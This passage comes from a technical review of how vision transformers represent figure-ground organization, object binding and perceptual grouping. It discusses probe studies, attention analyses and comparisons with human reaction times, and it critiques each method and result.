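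The probes look worse by cross-entropy than by accuracy. The study defines information gain as the spatial prior's loss minus the probe's loss. For BEiT-3-L on convexity, the probe's loss was 0.683 and the gain was 0.359, so the prior's loss was 1.042. Only 10 of the 25 models had a positive gain. The prior is also a weak baseline on these images, because it assigns a high probability to the figure being in the middle. Guessing 50 percent for every patch gives a loss of 0.693, and only BEiT-3-L did better. The probes trained on photographs thus tend to label the convex side as figure, but they often give a high probability to the wrong label for individual patches.

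The parallelism results are less clear. A rule that chooses by area scored 62.7 percent, probably because the stripe usually covers less than half of the image. Only DINOv2-L and BEiT-3-L beat that score, and only slightly. For symmetry, accuracies ranged from 50.1 to 56.7 percent, and the researchers see no clear preference for the symmetrical region.

Larger models did significantly better than smaller ones on photographs, retextured images, surroundedness and parallelism, but not on convexity or symmetry. Masked models did better than supervised classifiers on retextured images and convexity. This advantage may not come from masked training, because the BEiT and BEiT-3 models in the study had also been fine-tuned with ImageNet labels.

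### Decodability and transfer

The direct scores in the table come from a probe trained on symmetrical and asymmetrical columns. This probe can use any direction in the activations that separates the two, so its score measures whether symmetry is decodable. The photo scores come from a probe trained on photographs. This probe's direction is fixed, and it separates objects from backgrounds. Its score on the symmetry images measures whether symmetry moves the activations along that direction.

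A probe trained on photographs can perform at chance on symmetry images even when a probe trained directly on those images makes no mistakes. Suppose the first entry of a token measures how object-like the patch is, and the second is +1 in a symmetrical region and −1 in an asymmetrical one. Training on photographs gives $\mathbf{w}=(3,0)$. If neither region of a symmetry image looks like an object, the tokens are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and this probe outputs 0.5 for both. A directly trained probe with $\mathbf{w}=(0,3)$ outputs 0.95 for the symmetrical region and 0.05 for the asymmetrical one.

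BEiT-3-L comes close to this pattern. Its direct probe found the symmetrical region for 80.2 percent of patches, but its photograph-trained probe scored 50.1 percent. This model's activations therefore contain information about symmetry, but that information doesn't appear to be linked to being an object. A study that trained only direct probes would have counted symmetry among the figure-ground cues that vision transformers have learned. For convexity, direct probes would have scored above 90 percent on almost every model and hidden how weakly convexity is linked to figure assignment.

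Texture seems to interfere with symmetry. In the earlier version of the study, DINOv3-L's accuracy was 99.8 percent on symmetry images without textures and 61.1 percent on those with textures. With direct probes, it is also unclear again what the probe itself has learned, so they need their own random-weight controls.

A probe could also score about 50 percent because the study counts a patch as figure when $p$ exceeds 0.5. On unfamiliar images, the probe might rank the patches correctly but give nearly all of them a $p$ above 0.5. If half of the patches are figure, its accuracy would then be about 50 percent. A measure that uses only the ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve, would distinguish this from a real failure to transfer.

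### Which layer holds the information

Figure-ground information usually peaked in the middle layers. In the earlier version of the study, the median peak was at about 60 percent of the network's depth (around layer 7 of 12 or layer 14 of 24). The DINO models kept nearly all of the information up to the last layer, while the other families lost more, so comparing only the last layers would favour DINO.

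Probes on early layers worked on photographs but fell to about chance on the controlled images. They had probably learned position and texture, which are enough to score well on photographs. A researcher who tested only on photographs would therefore place the emergence of figure-ground organization several layers too early.

Choosing a layer on photographs can also make a cue look weaker than it is. For convexity and parallelism, layers after the chosen one often showed a stronger preference. In some models, the later layers favoured the parallel stripe much more, which counts against the simple rules as an explanation for those models. But picking the best of 24 layers on the test images would favour layers that scored well by chance. Choosing the layer on one half of the controlled images and reporting the score on the other half would avoid this bias.

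### From figure-ground labels to completed contours

For contour completion, the most useful result is that a patch token can carry a label that its own pixels don't determine. Once the fills have been swapped, a patch of random texture inside a convex region looks just like one outside it, so the label must depend on attention to other patches. A contour completed across blank patches would depend on attention in the same way. The layers where the label can still be decoded from retextured images are therefore reasonable places to look for completed contours.

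But none of these images requires completion, because every boundary is visible as a change of texture or colour and no part of any shape is hidden. The study also left out patches that a contour runs through, which contain both figure and ground. Its labels come from photographs in which a person marked the main object, so "figure" means roughly "what the photograph is of". That overlaps with the figure in Rubin's vase, but a model could encode what a photograph is of without encoding which side owns a boundary. The study did not test human observers on the same images, so the similarity to human vision is only qualitative.

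To test the same probes on Kanizsa figures, a researcher could take one trained on photographs, choose its layer using retextured images, and apply it to the blank patches inside an aligned Kanizsa square and to the same patches in the rotated and outward-facing controls. The discs surround these patches in every version, so being surrounded can't alone explain a difference. If the probability of figure rises only for the aligned discs, the model is treating a blank area as a surface. These probes are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, so the researcher should first test them on the drawn square. A positive result would be evidence for an illusory surface but wouldn't show where its edges run. Locating the edges would require training the probe on mixed patches, labeled with the position and direction of the boundary inside them.

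## Testing whether two patches are encoded as one object

A figure-ground probe reads one patch at a time. In a photograph of two overlapping zebras, the probe can label every zebra patch as figure without showing which legs go with which head. Binding means encoding that separate patches belong to the same object. Amodal completion, such as seeing the bar continue behind the square, depends on binding.

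### Why the probe needs two tokens

Belonging to the same object is a relation between patches, not a property of a single patch. A linear probe can't get around this by predicting an object's number from one token, because the numbers are arbitrary. If a photograph contains two zebras, either could be zebra 1, so the probe has no fixed direction to learn across images. Class labels are consistent across images, but they don't distinguish one zebra from the other.

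The simplest probe for two tokens $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ applies the same weights to both and adds the results, $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}+b)$. This probe can't work in general. Suppose all patches of object A have the token $\mathbf{u}$ and all patches of object B have the token $\mathbf{v}$. Before the sigmoid, a pair within A scores $2\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}+b$, a pair within B scores $2\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}+b$, and a mixed pair scores halfway between them. A probe that accepts both same-object pairs must also accept the mixed pair.

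A quadratic probe multiplies the entries of one token by those of the other, so it can respond to agreement between them:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{y}^{\top}+b)$$

The tokens are row vectors here, and $\mathbf{W}$ is symmetric, so the order of the two patches makes no difference.

For an invented example, take a photograph of two identical cars and tokens with two entries. The first entry describes what the patch looks like, and the second is positive on car A and negative on car B. A wheel of car A has the token $\mathbf{x}=(2,1)$, a window of car A has $\mathbf{y}=(-1,1)$, and the same wheel on car B has $\mathbf{z}=(2,-1)$. Training gives $b=-1$ and

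$$\mathbf{W}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}=(1,4)$. For the wheel and window of car A, $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{y}^{\top}=-1+4=3$, and the probability is $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$. For the two wheels, $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}^{\top}=2-4=-2$, and the probability is $\sigma(-3)\approx 0.05$. Because the wheels look alike, a plain dot product reverses this ranking, giving 3 for the two wheels and −1 for the wheel and window.

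This $\mathbf{W}$ is diagonal, so it uses each entry separately. If the model stored the same tokens rotated by 45 degrees, each entry would mix appearance with identity, and the equivalent matrix would have 2.25 on the diagonal and −1.75 off it. A probe restricted to a diagonal $\mathbf{W}$ can't represent that matrix, so comparing the diagonal and full versions tests whether the information lies in a few dedicated entries.

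An attention head also compares tokens quadratically, since it takes the dot product of a query from one and a key from the other. Information that a quadratic probe can decode is therefore in roughly the form that attention can use. The forms are not identical because a head with queries of length 64 uses a matrix of rank at most 64, while a full $\mathbf{W}$ has no such limit.

### Decoding pairs of patches in photographs

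*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* by Li, Salehi, Ungar and Kording (2025) is the main study to use this probe. They called the relation "IsSameObject" and worked mostly with DINOv2-Large, a 24-layer model. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. Each image was 518 by 518 pixels, which gives 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In each pass through the data, the researchers sampled 64 patches per image and trained the probe on the pairs among them.

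They compared the linear, diagonal and full quadratic probes with two that classify each patch separately. One predicts the object's class, and the other predicts which object in the image it is. Both turn each patch's token into a list of probabilities and score a pair of patches by the dot product of their lists. If the class probe assigns 90 percent to "car" and 10 percent to "road" for both wheels in the example, the score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, even though the wheels are on different cars.

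From the middle layers on, the full quadratic probe beat all the others. Its advantage over the class probe suggests that the tokens contain more than object categories, and its advantage over the diagonal probe suggests that the information is spread over many dimensions. The quadratic probe's best accuracy was 90.2 percent, at layer 18 counting from zero. Always answering "different" is correct for 72.6 percent of pairs, so the probe made about 64 percent fewer errors than that rule. A single threshold on the distance between the two patch embeddings reached 77.16 percent.

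The table gives the best accuracy for each model. The layer numbers count from zero and follow from the relative depths in the paper.

| Model | Best accuracy | Points above 72.6% | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 | 11 of 0–11 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 | 9 of 0–11 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 18 of 0–23 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 | 30 of 0–39 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2% | 11.6 | 9 of 0–23 |
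| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 10.3 | 15 of 0–23 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 3.7 | 3 of 0–23 |

In DINOv2-Large, accuracy starts to rise in the middle layers and peaks late. In the supervised model and CLIP, it stays fairly level across layers, so the layer where it peaks is less informative. MAE's accuracy stays near the baseline throughout. Li, Salehi and colleagues conclude that models acquire binding from particular training objectives. They suggest that DINO's objective rewards binding by matching different crops of the same objects. To match the patch grids, they cut the enlarged image into crops for CLIP, so CLIP never processed the whole scene at once. This may have lowered its score.

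### Identical cars

To test whether the probe separates individual objects or only kinds of object, the researchers built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it picked out the individual car, and in later layers it treated all the red cars as one object. In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, scores for pairs with one patch on each car were close to 0 before layer 12 and had a strong peak at 1 by the last layer. Overall accuracy can still be high at layer 18 because most patch pairs in ordinary photographs don't involve identical neighbouring objects.

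The model must use position to help tell the copies apart, because the tokens of identical patches initially differ only in their position embeddings. The researchers also trained a probe to predict each patch's coordinates, and its error rose markedly at layer 21. They take this as support for their view that the model uses position to separate similar objects and later discards it.

They also looked for the part of the activations that holds the binding information. They assume that each token is a sum of features and binding,

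$$\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}_i.$$

If patch $i$ looks the same on cars A and B, the features roughly cancel in the difference $\mathbf{h}_{B,i}-\mathbf{h}_{A,i}$, which leaves the difference in binding. The researchers used four identical cars with the same grid alignment and computed these differences between car A and each of the other three. The differences formed three cleanly separated clusters in the first three principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The researchers conclude that binding lies in a low-dimensional subspace. But corresponding patches on two copies also differ in position, and this method counts any difference in position as binding. The clusters could therefore appear just because the model encodes where each car is.

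### Shuffling the binding component

To check whether the model uses the information the probe finds, the researchers first compared the probe's scores with the attention weights of the next layer. They report a modest correlation in middle layers (0.163 and 0.201 in their two examples). For a more direct test, they changed the tokens at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the probe's matrix to extract a binding component from each token, then shuffled these components among the patches of an image. In a second version, they used the true object outlines to move each patch's component towards the average for its object.

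They retrained simple segmentation heads on the changed activations and measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area.

| Change at layer 18 | Segmentation by class | Segmentation by object | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half the components shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All components shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
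| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% | – |

Shuffling everything lowered segmentation by object by about 7 points and raised the DINO loss by about 9 percent. This shows that the shuffled component matters, but the paper reports no control that shuffles another component of the same size, so part of the damage may come from disturbing features unrelated to binding. The gain in segmentation by object from using the true outlines is also unsurprising, because the outlines supply part of the answer.

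Li, Salehi and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They assume that the probe cleanly separates features from binding, and they don't establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on later tasks. They tested only segmentation, and they leave open how the different training objectives produce binding.

### How far the signal reaches

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can get a high average score just by classifying nearby patches as the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) measured how the probe's output for same-object pairs changes with the distance between the patches. The main tests used DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large on ADE20K, with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs in training.

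The table shows the mean probability of "same object" in DINOv3-Large for two object sizes. The two patches in every pair belong to one object.

| Distance in patches | 0–3 | 3–6 | 6–10 | 10–15 | 15–22 | 22–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects of 32–64 patches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Objects of over 64 patches | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The probability falls in almost the same way for both sizes, so the distance between the patches matters more than the size of the object. Singal fits the fall with

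$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\lambda$ the length scale and $c$ a floor that doesn't depend on distance. On COCO, another collection of photographs, the probability in DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. The fit gave $\lambda\approx 5.5$ patches and $c\approx 0.43$. For every 5.5 patches of extra distance, the part above the floor shrinks to 37 percent of its previous value. CLIP gave similar values (7.6 patches and 0.42). In MAE the probe was barely above chance, so there was no decay to measure.

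The length scale of the decay is unstable, ranging from 7.1 to 15.7 patches across four layers of DINOv2. Singal treats only the existence of the decay as reliable. The decay appeared with all three kinds of probe, including a small neural network.

Several other results fit a signal of limited range:

- **Large objects.** The probe accepted 97.5 percent of same-object pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6 percent on objects of more than 64.
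- **Neighbours of the same class.** It was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Matching the pairs by distance left a gap of 12.6 points. A classifier based on cosine similarity had a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so similar features explain less than half of the effect.
- **Parts.** It linked a part, such as a handle, to the rest of its object as often as it linked two patches within the whole.
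- **Occlusion.** Occluded objects at first seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better. After matching by object size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2.

Singal interprets the floor as a trace of object class, mainly because the floor tends to be high in the layers where the same-class gap is large. With four layers per model, this evidence is only suggestive. The interpretation also fits poorly with the test on identical cars, where DINOv2 merged the cars towards the top of the network. Singal instead found the largest same-class gap in the middle (13.5 points) and the smallest in the last layer (4.0 points).

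### Object identity or local coherence

The 90 percent accuracy suggests that the model encodes which object a patch belongs to, wherever the patch lies, but the decay in probability suggests that it encodes local coherence instead, linking nearby patches and relying on class for more distant ones. The decay alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The probe may have learned the decay from its training pairs. Patches that are far apart usually belong to different objects, and the tokens contain position, so a probe can use distance as evidence. Suppose the training set has three different-object pairs for every same-object pair at a distance of 20 patches. A probe that could read only distance would correctly output a same-object probability of 0.25 at that distance, and a higher one for nearer pairs. Singal balanced the numbers of same-object and different-object pairs in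 training, but describes matching them by distance only for the evaluation. All three kinds of probe were trained on such pairs, so their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation.

Comparing same-object pairs with pairs from different objects of the same class at each distance would separate the two readings. If the averages at 20 patches were 0.45 and 0.20, the model would still distinguish the objects at that range, even though both values are below 0.5. If both were 0.45, the model would distinguish only objects of different classes at that range, not objects within a class.

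*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test, which covered eight pretrained Base models and trained no binding probe. The same-object and different-object patch pairs all came from objects of one category and were balanced at every distance and direction. Each comparison was scored by its AUC, the probability of ranking a random same-object pair above a random different-object pair. On COCO, proximity alone gave an AUC of 0.79 before balancing and about 0.5 after. Cosine similarity between tokens gave only 0.55 to 0.63. Comparisons inside selected attention heads reached 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the model.

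A harder version of the test used pairs of different body parts, such as a head and a torso, from the same person or from two people. In one DINOv2 attention head, the average location that each patch attends to distinguished same-person pairs from two-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity. Neither class nor closeness can explain this result, and similar appearance is an unlikely explanation, so it is good evidence that some attention heads distinguish individuals. However, the scores combine pairs at all distances, so they don't show whether the distinction weakens as patches get farther apart. None of these studies reports a quadratic probe trained and tested on pairs matched in this way at each distance.

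Sabri and colleagues also qualify two earlier conclusions. When they pasted identical zebras into a scene, heads at layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2 and DINOv3 still distinguished the copies, so the network may still distinguish identical cars even when a probe near the top merges them. In MAE, the best attention head reached 0.81, as high as in any other model, so MAE's low probe score may mean that the information is hard to read from its tokens rather than absent from its processing.

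### Two fragments and the contour between them

Binding covers only the part of amodal completion that links the visible pieces, not the part that determines the hidden shape. *pix2gestalt* (2024), which describes an image generator for partly hidden objects, makes a similar distinction between recognizing an object from its visible parts and synthesizing the missing regions.

There is little direct evidence even for the link. Li, Salehi and colleagues show a photograph of overlapping deer in which their probe retrieves disconnected regions of the same deer, but this example only illustrates the link and doesn't measure it. Singal's occlusion result doesn't measure how well the probe links patches on opposite sides of an occluder either, because ADE20K marks whole objects as occluded, and most patch pairs from such an object may lie on the same visible piece.

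Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, did find an effect of occlusion. They measured how well a probe can recover which combinations of features are present, such as a brown cube and a red cylinder. When they lowered the camera in computer-generated scenes so that objects hid more of one another, the share of this information that the probe recovered from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7 to 45.0 percent. This doesn't contradict Singal's result, because they used one summary of the whole image rather than pairs of patches. Occlusion may also hide the features that the probe needs.

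A direct test of the link would show two ends of a bar on either side of a square and compare them with misaligned ends of the same colour and the same distance apart. *I Walk the Line* (2026) found, using identical blobs and scrambled controls, that continuity of the outline matters to such probes. The test also needs to vary the width of the square. If the square is eight patches wide, the nearest visible patches of the bar are nine patches apart. With a length scale of 5.5 patches, the local part of Singal's signal would fall to about a fifth of its value at zero distance.

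There is even less evidence about the hidden part of an object. No known study trains a simple probe on a frozen vision transformer to predict how far an object extends behind an occluder. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a system for reconstructing fossil leaves, in which a decoder is trained to predict the complete outline of broken or buried leaves from DINOv3's activations. The decoder produced only a generic rounded shape when DINOv3 was frozen, but its outlines followed the particular leaf when DINOv3 was trained as well.

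This suggests that the pretrained activations contain little accessible information about a leaf's specific hidden outline. But the decoder was trained on complete outlines, so even the rounded shape may come from the decoder and not from DINOv3. *Learnable Shape Prototypes with Occlusion-Geometry-Guided Injection for Amodal Instance Segmentation* (2026) keeps DINOv2 frozen but supplies the outline of the visible part as input and trains extra modules to complete it, so its results can't show what DINOv2 alone represents.

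A probe for hidden extent would need labels for what lies behind the occluder. The usual labels assign those patches to the square, so a pairwise probe trained on them learns that the square and the bar are different objects, which is correct for the visible surfaces. Straight bars also make the test too easy, because the height of a straight bar halfway across the square is the average of its heights at the two sides. A linear probe could calculate this from a token that describes only the visible ends. A researcher could train the probe on fully visible bars and apply it unchanged to the patches of the square. If the probe detected the hidden contour, that would mean the model encodes it much like a visible one. A failure would be harder to interpret, because people don't see an edge there either, and a network might use a separate code for hidden contours.

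## What attention patterns show about grouping

Probes can show that a patch token contains information about other patches, but not how the information got there. In a vision transformer, it can only have come through attention, so researchers also look for grouping in the attention patterns. They can measure several quantities for each attention head, and whether two patches appear to be grouped can depend on which quantity they measure.

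### Affinities, weights and head outputs

For tokens $i$ and $j$, a head of ViT-B/16 computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{64}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \mathbf{o}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j\mathbf{W}_O.$$

The **query-key affinity** $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The softmax turns the affinities into the **attention weights** $A_{ij}$. The **head output** $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the vector the head adds to the residual stream.

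An attention weight can be small even when the affinity between two tokens is high, because the weight also depends on all the other tokens. Suppose a gap patch has an affinity of 2 with one inducer patch and 0 with every other token. If there were only two other tokens, the inducer's weight would be $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or about 0.79. With the 197 tokens of a real image, it is $e^2/(e^2+196)$, or about 0.04.

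A large attention weight can also carry little information. In this invented example, a gap patch attends to three other patches, and each value is a vector with two entries.

| Source patch | Weight | Value after the output matrix | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank corner | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| Left disc | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) |
| Right disc | 0.1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.4) |

The head's output is (0.08, 0.8), with the first component coming from the corner and the second from the two discs. The discs together contribute ten times as much as the corner, although an attention map would show the corner eight times brighter than either disc. Even a large contribution from the corner wouldn't help explain completion if it were the same for aligned and rotated discs.

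Some studies use "affinity" more loosely, for any similarity between the vectors of two patches, such as the dot product of two keys or the cosine similarity of two tokens. Attention never compares two keys, so this kind of affinity shows which patches have similar features, not which ones exchange information.

### What class-token maps leave out

The most common visualization of attention shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch. In models trained with DINO, these maps often outline the main object. But they show only 196 of a head's weights, and leave out another 38,416 that relate patches to each other.

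In the earlier photograph of two overlapping zebras, if the class token gives every zebra patch the same weight, its attention map shows one striped region. The map would look the same whether the patches on each leg attended to their own zebra's body or to the other's. With a Kanizsa figure, the gap between the discs might be dark in the map even if its patches had combined information from both discs and represented an edge, because the class token doesn't have to attend to those patches.

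In later layers, patch tokens already mix information from across the image, so a large attention weight on a patch doesn't mean that the head is using that patch's own pixels.

### Grouping by similarity

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argued in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that the name "attention" is misleading. They showed that self-attention is mathematically a special case of relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique in which each part of an image repeatedly adjusts its label to agree with compatible parts. When tokens have similar features, the attention head averages their values, which makes them more alike. Attention in the psychological sense instead selects part of the input for further processing, and in people it also involves feedback, which a vision transformer lacks.

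One study tested a family of vision transformers on artificial images and found that their attention modules grouped figures that shared a feature such as colour. In another test, one item differed from all the rest, like a single red disc among green ones. People notice such an item at once, but the attention modules generally gave more salience to the other items or to the background. Similarity grouping could produce this result, because the identical items match one another and the odd one doesn't match any of them.

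Mehrani and Tsotsos released their preprint in March 2023, before DINOv2 and DINOv3, the models in which later studies found the strongest grouping. Their argument doesn't imply that every head groups similar tokens, because queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so a head can also learn to match tokens that differ. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) examined these matrices in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They found that in many models, especially classifiers, early layers attended more to similar tokens and later layers increasingly to dissimilar ones, which can supply context.

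In an illusory-contour display such as a Kanizsa figure, a blank patch in the gap between discs looks like every other blank patch and unlike the discs. A head that linked only similar patches would group the gap with the background. Some head has to link patches that look different to bring information about the discs into the gap. Evidence of similarity grouping is therefore not evidence of completion, and similarity grouping can even work against completion in these figures.

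### Predicting how quickly people group

*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) compared affinities with human behaviour. In the experiment, 72 students saw photographs from COCO with one dot at the centre and another about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, and pressed a button to report whether both dots were on the same object. Each of the 255 images in the analysis had four versions (same or different object, close or far), which gave 1,020 trials. The researchers matched the distances so that students couldn't work out the answer from distance alone.

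The students were right 90 percent of the time. They responded faster when the dots were on the same object, and fastest when those dots were also close together. When the dots were on different objects, distance made little difference. This pattern fits the idea that attention spreads gradually through an object from the first dot.

The researchers built a model of this spread from the last layer of a pretrained network:

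1. Start at the patch under the central dot and compute its affinity with every other patch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Add the patches whose affinity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, provided they connect to the current region.
3. Average the affinity maps of all the patches in the region, lower the threshold, and repeat for up to 20 steps.

The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the region takes to reach the second dot, or 21 if it never does. The networks were not trained on this task, though the researchers tried several thresholds for each one.

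The best version used queries from DINOv2-Base, and its predictions had a modest rank correlation of 0.252 with the students' average times. MAE reached 0.234, while two convolutional ResNet-50 networks reached only 0.116 and 0.103. The model also predicted a distance effect for dots on different objects, which people didn't show. This is probably because the falling threshold eventually lets the region spread beyond the object, and it then reaches nearby dots first.

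Adeli and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well affinities alone separate an object's patches from the rest of the image. DINOv2-Base scored 0.877 with queries and 0.870 with keys, but 0.770 with values. MAE scored 0.850 with queries, well above the 0.61 to 0.62 of the convolutional networks. This agrees with Sabri and colleagues' finding that MAE's attention heads distinguish objects much better than the binding probe's results on its tokens suggested.

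### Supervised and self-supervised models compared

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to nine models, including supervised transformers and DINOv3. They apparently reused the human data from 2023, since the numbers of participants, images and trials are the same.

The main change is that they trained a small network to predict reaction time from the two patch tokens under the dots, instead of letting attention spread. They trained it on 90 percent of the trials and tested it on the rest, rotating which trials were held out. They then divided each model's correlation by 0.42, the average correlation between two halves of the participants, because no model can be expected to match people much better than people match one another. In a separate test, they trained another small network on about 30,000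 additional dot pairs to judge whether both dots were on the same object.

| Model | Same-object judgement | Correlation with human times | Divided by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 91.9% | 0.348 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 89.0% | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3, convolutional | 86.7% | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 80.7% | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 76.5% | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Supervised ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | 72.2% | 0.247 | 0.59 |
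| Supervised ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 70.6% | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21k | 67.4% | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k | 60.0% | 0.197 | 0.47 |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from far more images than the original DINO, so their lead may partly reflect the amount of data. But the original DINO and MAE did better than both supervised transformers without that advantage, which suggests that the training objective also matters. The convolutional DINOv3 learned from a DINOv3 transformer, so a network can represent this structure without attention if it learns it from another model.

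These correlations are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the new readout was trained on human reaction times. It could have learned simple patterns, such as that people answer quickly when two dots are close together on the same object. Adeli and colleagues checked this for DINOv3 by computing the correlation within each of the four conditions, and it was still between 0.32 and 0.43. A linear readout also ranked the models in the same order.

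They then measured how well the cosine similarity between tokens separates an object from its surroundings. Models with better separation also predicted human times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine models. In DINOv3, the separation grew stronger towards the last layer, where all 12 heads contributed similarly.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers changed the similarities directly. They retrained the last layer of the supervised transformers to classify images while matching DINOv3's **Gram matrix**, the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches. The normalized correlation with human times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 in one model and to 0.70 in the other. Matching DINOv3's class token instead gave no improvement (0.59 and 0.58). This is good evidence that the relations between patches matter and that the class token is not a substitute for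 them.

None of this required completion, since the dots always lay on visible parts of objects. Researchers could apply the same measure to a partly hidden bar, with one dot on each visible end, and compare people's reaction times with how readily a model links the ends.

### Kanizsa figures in a masked autoencoder

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested actual Kanizsa figures in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*. They used a ViT-B trained with MAE and examined the outputs of certain attention heads rather than their weights. They reduced each patch's activation to its first three principal components, shown as red, green and blue. They used the same components for every image, so the colours can be compared across images.

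The region of the illusory triangle has a different colour from the background when the inducers are aligned, but not when they are misaligned. The maps cover the whole patch grid, which implies that the encoder received every patch. The display therefore concerns an illusory surface, even though the model was trained on masked completion. In other images, the blank spaces between the dots of a curve have a similar colour to the dots, and squares close together share a colour.

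They also used the first principal component as a scale from figure to ground. In photographs, negative values tended to mark the object and positive values the background. Across 1,495 photographs with outlined objects, the distributions for figure and ground were clearly separate, and a convolutional network trained with MAE gave a similar result. In artificial images with a convex and a concave region, the convex region usually had the value typical of figures. In one example, adding a margin around the image reversed which region was assigned to figure and which to ground.

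The Kanizsa result is only qualitative. Li, Wen and colleagues don't identify the head or report a statistic for the difference between aligned and misaligned figures. Some of the model's 144 heads might show a triangle-shaped patch of colour by chance or because they respond to the direction of the notches. A stronger test would be to choose the head using one set of figures, then measure the difference between the inside and the outside of the triangle on another set that includes outward-facing notches. The result is a good reason to run this test, but it doesn't establish the layer at which completion emerges.

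### A test of scrambled arrangements

Because the displays were qualitative, Li, Wen and colleagues also developed a numerical test, the Distorted Spatial Relationship Testbench (DiSRT). Each trial contains one original photograph and two distorted versions that keep its local textures but scramble its layout. The model's answer is the image whose final-layer activation differs most from the other two, measured by cosine distance. Chance accuracy is one third.

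In the human version, 32 people completed 16,800 trials. They saw the three images for 800 milliseconds, had another 1,200 milliseconds to choose the most different one, and received no feedback. After every ten normal trials, the researchers inserted a trial with two intact images and one distorted image, so that people couldn't succeed by always choosing the intact image.

Most supervised models did worse than people, while some trained with MAE or CLIP did better. Finetuning on ImageNet classification lowered the score regardless of pretraining. One MAE-pretrained convolutional network scored 69.8 percent after finetuning. Keeping just the strongest activations in some of its layers raised the score to 94.6 percent, so finetuning had not entirely removed the information.

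DiSRT doesn't measure completion, because no contour or surface is missing from the original photograph. A model can distinguish a scrambled image of a dog from an intact one without representing anything in a gap. Li, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that DiSRT doesn't directly test Gestalt laws. They see it as a test of the ability to relate distant parts of an image, which those laws require, and they describe the link between the two as correlational.

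The scores may also reflect a simpler cue, leftover noise in the distorted images. To save time, the researchers made these images from random noise with 10 optimization steps instead of 100, so the two distorted images could share noise that the original lacks. In supervised transformers, scores were already close to 100 percent in early layers, which could mean that these layers either relate distant parts very well or detect this noise.

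### Recognizing two objects made of the same pieces

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to show a wolf, for example, and another way to show an elephant. The main set has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model recognizes both animals:

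$$\text{CSS}=\frac{\text{pairs with both images correct}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A model that relied only on the pieces would give the same answer both times. At most one of those answers could be right, so the model would score zero. Independent guesses would score 1/81, or about 1.2 percent.

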